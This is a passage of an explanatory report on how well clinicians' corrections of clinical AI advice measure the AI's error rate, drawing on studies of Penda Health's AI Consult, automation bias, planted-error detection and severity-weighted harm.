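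These objections cast real doubt on the AI's ten-point lead in optimal ratings. They do much less to support premise 1, which requires the physician to have been right in essentially all of the 199 disagreements. Unblinded company adjudicators might well have favoured the AI in close cases, but premise 1 would hold only if they had misjudged about 150 visits. Physicians also had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and the researchers don't know how often they did, so many of the disagreements may be two independent opinions rather than corrections.

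### Red warnings in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check decisions its staff have already drafted. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year qualification and work largely without a doctor. The tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Whenever a clinician finishes part of a patient's notes, the model reads them and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a warning she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change the plan or leave it unchanged.

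*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits. In about half of them, clinicians had the AI tool. In the rest, the tool ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. At first this was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the warnings were acting on few of them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

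A correction rate depends on more than the AI. The underlying model stayed the same throughout, yet refusals of its most serious warnings roughly halved. Better prompts and quicker responses may explain some of the fall, but Penda attributed much of it to how it managed its staff. A company could lower its correction rate through similar management, even if its AI had not improved.

The unresolved warnings did tend to mark worse care. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found these rates of clinically meaningful error:

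| Part of the visit | Last warning red | Last warning yellow | Last warning green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Visits that ended in red had twice as many treatment errors as visits that ended in green, but the colour did not predict errors in testing. The table also includes clinicians who never saw a warning, so it measures how well red predicts error but provides less evidence about why clinicians refused. The error ratings were also imperfect, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. The physicians relied on the same notes as the model, so a badly written note could both trigger a red warning and make the care look bad.

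In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had an expert panel review 1,000 red-alert warnings. The panel rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. If anything short of full compliance counts as a correction, clinicians corrected the AI in 80.5% of cases, while the panel faulted 4.2% of its advice.

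Even if all 82 alerts rated neutral or worse were among the 232 that clinicians rejected outright, the other 150 rejections (65%) would be of advice that the panel considered sound. The panel also judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. But sound advice is not always useful. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer said that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helped her about half the time.

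The trial could not show whether better compliance would have helped patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range of 45% lower to 8% higher. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Experts who read the notes judged most refusals in Nairobi to be mistakes, but it isn't known how many of those mistakes affected patients' outcomes.

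Penda's clinicians also accepted some bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from mid-2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of the system. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of these made it into the final notes. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team had audited 100 cases from the early months of that version and found no unsafe advice. If harmful advice appeared in 7.8% of cases, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 3 in 10,000. The two groups of reviewers must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases, so the choice of reviewers can matter as much as having a review at all.

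### Sorting the reasons

Most corrections in these studies fit one of six explanations. The patient-preference example is invented, and the others resemble cases in Zeltzer and colleagues or in Singh and colleagues.

| Reason for the correction | Example | Was the advice wrong for this patient? |
|---|---|---|
| AI error | The AI sends a healthy young patient with COVID-19 to the emergency department | Yes |
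| Clinician error | The physician skips a urine culture that the AI advised for repeated infections | No |
| Patient preference | The patient wants a 30-day supply because she can't pay for 90 days | Usually not |
| Information the AI lacked | The patient denies breathlessness in the chat, then mentions it on video | Yes |
| Local practice | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the drug | Usually not |
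| Inability to carry out the advice | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug, so he refers the patient elsewhere | No |

Missing information is the most disputable category, but these cases must count as AI errors when deciding whether to stop reviewing cases, because the patient would have received the wrong advice without the clinician. A developer could still fairly say that the AI reasoned well from what the patient had told it, and an engineer trying to improve the model would want to separate these cases from reasoning errors. In the K Health study, patients' changed stories and signs visible only on video, such as a mouth infection, explained roughly three in ten of the serious disagreements in which the physician did better.

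Corrections made to fit local practice also may or may not reflect a fault in the AI. A correction made only to follow a clinic's rule about signatures is not evidence about the AI's quality. But advice to order a test that the clinic cannot perform is a fault in the product, at least in that clinic, and Penda rewrote its prompts to stop the model from giving such advice.

Neither published classification has a category for patient preference. The adjudicators in the K Health study sorted their reasons by type of clinical mistake, and Singh and colleagues sort overrides into context, judgment, workflow, protocol and capability. If the only reason for a correction is that the patient wants something different, a reviewer using either scheme would have to put the case under "other" or in a category that doesn't quite fit.

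### Weighting corrections by clinician capability

Singh and colleagues propose using these differences when training clinical AI. Their main example is a class of heart failure drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors, which guidelines recommend but many primary care clinicians have never prescribed. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject the AI's recommendation to prescribe one because they don't trust themselves to manage the drug. A system that learns from corrections would count these rejections as evidence against the advice and stop giving it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

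They propose giving each clinician a capability score *κ* between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and weighting that clinician's responses by *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*. The constant *β*₀ gives everyone some influence, and *β*₁ sets how much that influence increases with capability. In their example, experienced internists override the heart failure advice 15% of the time and early-career nurse practitioners override it 80% of the time. The 15% would then be the better guide to the quality of the advice, and the gap between the groups would show who needs training or support.

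The choice of constants can decide the result. In an invented example where the weights count as votes, the 35 clinicians who reject the drug each score 0.2 and the 15 who accept it each score 0.9. With *β*₀ = 0.1 and *β*₁ = 1, the rejecting side has 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 votes and the accepting side has 15 × 1.0 = 15, so the recommendation stands. If *β*₀ is 0.5 instead, the rejecting side wins by 24.5 to 21. A real system would need to justify its constants.

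A deeper difficulty is that the method estimates a clinician's capability partly from how well the current model predicts her responses. A clinician who keeps catching a real fault in the AI could therefore be scored as less capable, and her corrections would then carry less weight. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity, and would test the trained model against patients' outcomes and reject it if its preferred actions went with worse results. That check requires separating the effect of a treatment from the many other reasons patients get better or worse, which they accept is hard.

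Singh and colleagues also warn that experts may share a bad habit, which the weighting would amplify. If a system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer correct the omission, so the system's override rate may look excellent. All of this is still a proposal from a company, Altitude, and its figures are illustrative. They say they will report validation separately.

Clinicians differ in how often they reject advice. In the study of kidney alerts, the 25 clinicians who overrode alerts most often rejected 95.0% of them, compared with 78.9% for the rest. But reviewers found the other clinicians' overrides only slightly more appropriate, which suggests that frequent rejection is a weak sign of poor judgment. It seems wiser to report correction rates separately by experience and specialty than to give a developer a formula for discounting the corrections it dislikes.

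### What a correction needs before it counts as an AI error

Clinicians should record a reason for each correction, preferably when they make it. Later reviewers can see that a physician shortened a prescription, but they often can't tell whether she distrusted the AI, had information it lacked, or was doing what the patient asked. Prescribing systems have prompted clinicians for reasons for years, with mixed success. Clinicians at a Saudi medical centre overrode 95% of alerts and gave no reason for 37.7% (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*). A short menu based on the six categories, with room for a sentence of explanation, would be more useful than a long list that busy clinicians skip.

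The recorded reason is only the clinician's account, and a clinician who has made a mistake will rarely select "clinician error". Someone else has to judge whether the original advice was right. This reviewer should not work for the developer or know which plan came from the AI. The adjudicators in the K Health study could tell from the format, but rewriting both plans in the same style would largely solve this. The reviewer should also have the information that the treating clinician had, including anything the patient said during the visit, or they will mistake well-informed corrections for needless ones.

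*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes one of the stronger study designs. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after reading an AI's feedback. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions. This design costs much more than reading charts, but using it on a sample of visits would be enough to show how much to trust cheaper reviews.

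Adjudicators won't settle every case, so a developer should report the unsettled corrections rather than drop them. Suppose clinicians review 1,000 AI recommendations and change 30. Adjudicators find that the AI was wrong in 12 of the 30 and right in 10, and can't decide about the other 8. The corrected cases then include between 12 and 20 AI errors, or 1.2% to 2.0% of all recommendations, compared with the 3% that premise 1 would imply.

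This adjustment in the AI's favour is fair, but it can't be large when the correction rate is already low. Even if the AI was right in all 30 cases, the estimate would fall by only three percentage points. If the AI was also wrong in 2% of the 970 recommendations that clinicians accepted, that would add about 19 errors and bring the total to between 31 and 39, more than the 30 corrections the developer started with. Having only the corrections adjudicated can lower the estimate but not raise it, because it misses errors in the accepted recommendations.

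## Errors that reviewers do not catch

The second premise of the argument for unsupervised use is that the recommendations clinicians accepted were right. This is close to true only if reviewers correct nearly all of the AI's errors. In studies that measured this, reviewers corrected from about 16% to nearly 90% of errors.

### Working back from corrections to errors

Suppose that a share *e* of an AI's recommendations are wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of the wrong ones (the detection rate) and change a share *f* of the sound ones (the false correction rate). Adding the two kinds of change gives the correction rate *c*:

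*c* = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The right-hand side equals *f* + *e*(*d* − *f*). Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *d* − *f* gives the AI error rate:

*e* = (*c* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is when their test for it makes mistakes. Here the reviewer is the test and an AI error is the disease, so *d* is the test's sensitivity and 1 − *f* is its specificity.

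Take a correction rate of 4% and a false correction rate of 1%. For 1,000 recommendations, rounded to whole cases, the equation gives:

| | Reviewers catch 90% of errors | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 34 | 61 | 125 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| Sound recommendations changed | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Total corrections | 40 | 40 | 40 |
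| Errors that get past review | 3 | 31 | 94 |

The same log of 40 corrections could come from an AI with a low error rate or a much higher one, depending on how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 90%, the AI errs in about 3.4% of cases and reviewers miss the error in 0.3% of cases. If they catch 25%, the AI errs in 12.5% of cases and reviewers miss the error in 9.4%.

The false correction rate, the share of sound recommendations that reviewers change, also matters, especially when there are few corrections. If reviewers catch 25% of errors, raising the false correction rate from 1% to 3% lowers the estimated error rate from 12.5% to 4.5%. A developer could fairly object to a critic who assumed reviewers were inattentive but ignored their needless changes. If reviewers change wrong and sound recommendations equally often, *d* equals *f* and the equation cannot be solved for the error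 rate, because the correction rate no longer depends on it.

A falling correction rate is just as ambiguous, and a company could present it as progress whether the AI has improved or reviewers are catching fewer of its errors. Suppose the rate drops from 4% to 2.5% over a year. If reviewers still catch half of the errors, the AI's error rate has fallen from 6.1% to 3.1%. But if the AI has not changed, reviewers now catch only about 26% of its errors, down from 50%, and the errors they miss have risen from 3.1% to 4.6% of all recommendations.

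### How many errors clinicians catch

Researchers can measure detection most directly by planting errors, because they then know which recommendations are wrong. Biro and colleagues did this in a study of physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and did about as badly with missing information as with false statements. If reviewers catch 30% of errors, a 4% correction rate implies that the AI is wrong about 13% of the time.

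*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study, published in September 2026, in which junior clinicians worked through simulated encounters with medical information from GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, or false statements, in that information. About 13% of the clinicians detected none, and detection did not improve when the stakes were higher. More experienced physicians might have done better.

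Experience did help in a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated these shares of the mammograms correctly:

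| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The last column may slightly understate how often they rejected bad advice, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and still choose another wrong one.

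*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

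Physicians offered only sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered flawed advice in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). If the flawed advice lowered accuracy only in those three cases, the physicians who received it got roughly 54% to 62% of them right. Even this range probably overstates how well reviewers catch errors, because some physicians may have got a case right without opening the AI's answer, which a physician approving renewals can't skip.

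In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues reported what happens when an AI gets worse while clinicians are using it. They told 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. Each participant then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI's accuracy was 90% in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%.

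In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they rejected the AI's advice. Their detection rate was 58%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The researchers had also paired each sound in that block with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants said without being asked directly that they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

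The trial also shows that a sudden rise in corrections can be a useful warning. In the first block, participants must have rejected between 9% and 29% of the AI's recommendations, depending on whether they caught the single wrong one. In the last block they rejected 58%. The rate had at least doubled, so someone watching the pooled figures would have seen that something was wrong even though most of the participants had not.

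Detection also depends on the kind of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department, where an AI drafted the discharge documents for 58 of the 117 children in the analysis. Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the AI had added (82%) but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). The combined detection rate of 55% is therefore a poor estimate for either kind of error.

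In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators in Nairobi reported a similar mistake. The AI had read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". A reviewer might easily notice that error, but many wrong expansions read smoothly, and the reviewer has to check the original shorthand to find them.

Clinicians in the emergency department edited 48 of the 58 drafts and still missed errors, so frequent editing doesn't prove careful review either. But the missed errors may have done little harm, since the raters found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records.

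Reviewers do much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and presumably caught the rest. A garbled sentence in a note often looks wrong, and a clinician can check a computer's reading against the tracing. A physician checking a renewal for a patient she has never met may have no comparable way to spot an error.

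### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake. A clinician may act on wrong advice, for example by approving a 90-day renewal because the software recommended it. She may also miss a problem because the software did not flag it, such as a drug interaction missing from its summary. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis, which estimated that wrong advice from clinical software raises the chance of a wrong clinical decision by 26%.

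Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's estimate. An earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other specialties.

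The 7% includes only cases in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement, so it doesn't mean that reviewers catch 93% of errors. It leaves out cases in which an expert was wrong without the AI and then accepted its wrong estimate, although in practice those errors would also reach the patient.

The experiment also measured anchoring, the influence of a first figure on a later judgement. Researchers often describe this with the weight of advice, (*F* − *I*)/(*A* − *I*), where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final answer. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees the AI's figure of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. They also cite a study of general practitioners judging cancer risk,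 in which the average weight was about 0.54.

Because of anchoring, a physician may correct only part of an AI's error. Suppose the AI recommends 40 mg of a drug when the right dose is 10 mg, and the physician reduces it to 20 mg. The log records a correction, and the equation would count the error as caught, but the patient still gets twice the right dose.

Time pressure seems to make review less reliable, but the evidence is mixed. Participants in the pathology experiment had a time limit for half of the images. They did not abandon correct judgements after wrong advice more often under the limit, but they relied on the AI more, and when it misled them their estimates were further from the truth. Outside medicine, some studies have found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others have found less.

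Vigilance may also fall when errors are rare. Suppose a physician reviews 50 renewals a day from an AI that errs in 1% of them. She encounters an error every two days on average, and if she catches a quarter of them, she finds one about every eight working days. On the other days she finds nothing, which may lead her to see checking as pointless. This is a plausible reason to expect low detection with a good AI, but the experiments above do not test it well. The mammogram study began with a run of correct suggestions, and the heart-sound trial changed the error rate in a fixed order, so neither isolates the effect of rarity.

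Once clinicians trust an AI, contrary evidence may do little to change their minds. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Similarly, Schlicker and colleagues found that as an AI got worse, participants lost confidence in their own diagnoses sooner than they lost trust in the AI. The researchers suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% may have led participants to question themselves instead of the system.

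But deferring to an AI is often the right decision. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In 395 of these they switched to its answer, and they were then right 95.9% of the time. In the 104 where they did not switch, their final diagnosis was right only 31.7% of the time. Over the whole study, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

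Simply urging reviewers to be more suspicious may therefore backfire. They would probably catch more errors but also reject more good advice, and an accurate AI gives far more good advice than bad. Raising the detection rate helps only if the false correction rate does not rise too much with it. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, participants scored 81% with the help of an AI that was right 90% of the time.

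Physicians who rarely interpret heart sounds or take drug histories without AI help may gradually lose skill at these tasks, and so become worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. Schlicker and colleagues raise this concern, but their trial could not test it. Participants' unassisted accuracy stayed level throughout, but 40 recordings are far too few for anyone's skills to fade. In the pathology experiment, more experienced experts relied less on the AI, which suggests that trainees who learn alongside an AI could be at greater risk. If reviewers lose skill, their detection rate and correction rate will both fall, and the AI will appear to be improving.

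### Remedies that researchers have tried

In the heart-sound trial, half of the participants had to form their own judgement before they saw the AI's. This did not improve their accuracy overall. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, they caught 52% of its errors, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. Answering first shows clinicians when they disagree with the AI, but they still have to decide which answer is right, and those who doubt themselves may accept the AI's.

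Asking for a first judgement may still be worthwhile because, if the software stores it, an auditor can later see which correct answers the clinician abandoned. An ordinary log records only that the clinician accepted the recommendation.

In the Pakistan trial, physicians did worse with flawed advice even though they had taken a 20-hour course. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Ashoo concludes that the training made no difference, but untrained physicians might have done even worse. Still, a hospital can't assume that staff who have taken a course will catch errors.

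General warnings about AI error have a modest effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could err reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, but the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. It is also much easier to know that some recommendations are wrong than to know which ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from the AI sometimes increase users' trust in wrong recommendations, so they are not a dependable remedy either.

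Pointing clinicians to the doubtful cases worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, who received six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on accuracy ratings of the advice from three AI models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

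The traffic light helps only if the other models detect the error. They may well detect one that a researcher has planted, but models trained on similar material may share an error that arises naturally, and then the light will be green. A physician might check a green case even less carefully than one with no light. The trial reported scores for diagnostic reasoning, not detection rates, so its results don't show how many of the planted errors the physicians caught.

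Missing information is particularly hard for AI checkers to find. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI judge, a model that reads a consultation transcript and the resulting clinical note and looks for problems. Each version scored pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single flaw. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omitted fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

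The judge performed better by first listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the complete ones. This method is useful but still misses most omissions. A physician could apply the same idea to renewals by checking a fixed list, such as the last kidney test, other medicines and new symptoms, instead of asking whether anything seems to be missing.

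### Three ways to measure detection

A hospital or company can estimate its own reviewers' detection rate by mixing recommendations it knows are wrong into the ordinary queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It blocks the rest before they reach a patient. This gives *d* for its own reviewers under their usual working conditions.

The false correction rate needs measuring at the same time, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study outside medicine, controlled for false positives when comparing groups. Its 639 students caught an average of 54% of the 12 planted errors.

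A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%. With a correction rate of 4% and a false correction rate of 1%, the AI error rate could be from about 5% to 14%.

Planted errors must also resemble the AI's own. Reviewers will seem better at catching errors than they are if the planted ones are too crude, and worse if the planted ones are too subtle. Omissions are especially hard to plant. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and 44% failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Planting errors frequently may also make reviewers more alert than usual, particularly if they know about the test.

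A second approach is blinded independent re-reading, in which another clinician assesses the same cases without knowing what the AI recommended or what the first reviewer did. If the re-reading identifies 30 wrong recommendations and the first reviewer had corrected 12 of them, the first reviewer's estimated detection rate is 12/30, or 40%. This estimate assumes that the 30 errors are typical of all the AI's errors. But errors that are hard for one physician to see are usually hard for another, so the estimate will tend to be too high.

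In Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, 12 doctors assessed summaries of 1,294 hospital stays without knowing which ones an AI had written. They approved 92% of the AI's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. Blinding removes any deference to the AI, but the doctors could still overlook errors, so 92% is not an accuracy rate.

Researchers need to keep the original drafts to isolate the effect of review. A small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, compared three sets of documents based on simulated patient records: unedited AI drafts, physician-reviewed drafts, and documents physicians wrote from scratch. A blinded reader who counts errors in the first two sets can see how many the reviewers removed and how many they introduced.

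Human readers are an imperfect reference standard. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. Some of these may be reasonable omissions in a short note. Even so, anyone who scored an AI against those notes would sometimes count correct output as an error.

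The third approach is to audit a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted. Suppose clinicians review 1,000 recommendations and correct 40, and adjudicators confirm that the AI was wrong in 30 of the 40. An auditor then examines 400 of the 960 accepted recommendations and finds that 12, or 3%, were wrong. At that rate, reviewers missed about 29 errors in all 960. The AI was therefore wrong about 59 times, and reviewers caught 30 of those errors, a detection rate of 51%.

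This is probably the most useful of the three methods for a service that is already running, because it uses real errors and estimates how many reach patients without needing the equation. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes for errors and the harm each error might cause. The sample must be random, because physicians who choose which notes to assess may pick those that caught their attention, and they are least likely to miss the errors in those notes.

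Audits can also miss errors. An auditor who sees the AI's recommendation and a colleague's approval has two reasons to agree, so it is better to hide both until she has reached her own view. She also needs more information than the reviewer had, or she may approve the same unsafe renewals. When missed errors are rare, a small audit may not find any.

### From experiments to practice

Laboratory studies may underestimate how often clinicians catch errors in practice. Participants know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, and they usually can't ask questions or open the full medical record. Researchers may also choose unusually plausible errors. Students and junior clinicians make up much of some samples, and the mammogram study suggests that more experienced colleagues would do better.

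These studies could also overstate how often physicians catch errors in practice. Participants know they are being studied, and they work in short sessions without other patients waiting. They also see errors far more often than they would with a good product, and catching some gives them reason to look for more. In the two diagnostic trials with ChatGPT, half of the recommendations offered to some physicians were wrong, and in the mammogram study 30% of the later suggestions were.

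Results from real clinical work fall between the laboratory extremes. In the emergency discharge trial, clinicians caught 27% of one kind of error and 82% of another. In Nairobi, clinicians kept about 42% of the harmful recommendations out of the final notes. The Nairobi clinicians had their own plan to compare with the AI's advice, whereas a physician reviewing a renewal usually starts from the AI's plan. None of these studies measured how often reviewers catch errors in prescription renewals, but they give little reason to think that clinicians catch nearly all errors just because the patients are real.

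In Utah, about 3% of the recommended renewals had no physician's approval even after a second reading. If the second readings were right, those are the real errors that the first reviewers caught. If the first reviewers catch 90% of errors, the AI is wrong in about 3.3% of renewals and they miss the error in 0.3%. If they catch half, the AI is wrong in 6% and they miss 3%. If they catch a quarter, it is wrong in 12% and they miss 9%. The agreement rates of 91% and 97% are consistent with all three cases.

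## Severity, volume and sample size: what a small percentage leaves out

Even if reviewers caught every mistake, so that a 3% correction rate meant a 3% AI error rate, premise 3 would still need testing. The errors must be few and mild enough to leave uncorrected, and clinicians must have reviewed enough cases to show that they are. In a small pilot, a low correction rate may not even establish that the true rate is below 5%.

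### Weighing errors by the harm they do

A system's expected harm is the sum, over every type of error, of how often the error happens multiplied by how much harm it does when nobody corrects it. With *p* for frequency and *h* for harm:

*H* = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃ + …

The two hypothetical systems below have each made 10,000 recommendations. A trivial edit, such as cutting a 90-day supply to 60 days, counts as 1 unit of harm, and a missed dangerous drug interaction counts as 1,000.

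| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial edits | 400 | 45 |
| Missed dangerous interactions | 0 | 5 |
| Correction rate | 4% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm without review | 400 | 5,045 |

System B has one eighth of System A's correction rate but would do more than twelve times the harm if nobody checked it. The weight of 1,000 is arbitrary, but the two totals are equal when 45 + 5*h* = 400, or *h* = 71, so System B is worse as long as one dangerous interaction matters more than 71 trivial edits.

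Severity weighting can also help a developer. If physicians correct 10% of an AI's prescription renewals but nearly all of the corrections are to the length of the supply, the developer can fairly argue that the 10% rate makes its product look worse than it is.

### A scale for medication errors

In 1996, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, a group of health organisations, introduced an index that many US hospitals use to grade medication errors. The invented examples in this table follow a patient who takes lisinopril and has started a potassium supplement, a combination that can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level.

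| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error | The software never asks about supplements |
| B | An error happens but does not reach the patient | The AI recommends the renewal and a physician stops it |
| C | The error reaches the patient without harm | She takes both, and her potassium stays normal |
| D | The patient needs monitoring, or treatment to prevent harm | A pharmacist notices and arranges a blood test |
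| E | Temporary harm that needs treatment | Her potassium rises and her doctor treats it |
| F | Temporary harm that needs a hospital stay | She spends two nights in hospital |
| G | Permanent harm | Her heart rhythm fails and she has lasting brain damage |
| H | The patient needs treatment to stay alive | Paramedics restart her heart |
| I | The error may have contributed to a death | She dies |

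The AI makes the same mistake in every row from B to I. The category depends on whether someone intervened and how the patient's body responded, so it partly reflects luck. In a pilot with case-by-case review, every error a physician catches is in category B, even one that could have killed the patient.

To judge unsupervised use, reviewers have to rate the harm each error would probably have caused if no one had corrected it. These ratings involve some guesswork, and it is better if two clinicians from outside the company rate each case separately. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals assess a proposed AI tool by both the severity and the likelihood of a safety event. They also want better records of near misses, which happen more often than harmful events and can expose a weakness before it hurts anyone. A correction log could be a useful record of near misses if it included severity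 ratings.

The index ranks errors but does not supply the weights for the formula. A hospital that does not want to decide how many hospital stays equal a death can report and limit the rate separately for each level of potential harm. It might tolerate harmless errors in 3% of cases but life-threatening ones in no more than one case in 10,000.

### Large volumes and misleading averages

A 3% error rate means 30 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and 30,000 in a million. If one in a hundred of those errors could put someone in hospital, a million recommendations would include 300 errors that serious.

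Physicians making the same million decisions would also make many errors, so the total alone is not an argument against the AI. But an error that one physician keeps repeating affects only her own patients, while a fault in widely used software can affect every similar patient until someone notices, though one repair can then fix it everywhere. Joyce and colleagues warn that hospitals' existing safety reports may miss consistent AI errors of this kind, and that frequent software updates can change the risks.

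An average correction rate can hide a repeated fault that affects only one drug or one group of patients. Suppose clinicians correct 30 of 1,000 prescription renewals, or 3%. Fifty of the renewals are for blood thinners, and clinicians correct 10 of those, or 20%. They correct 20 of the other 950, or 2.1%. If the company then adds 1,000 cholesterol renewals with 10 corrections, its overall rate falls to 2%, but patients on blood thinners are no safer.

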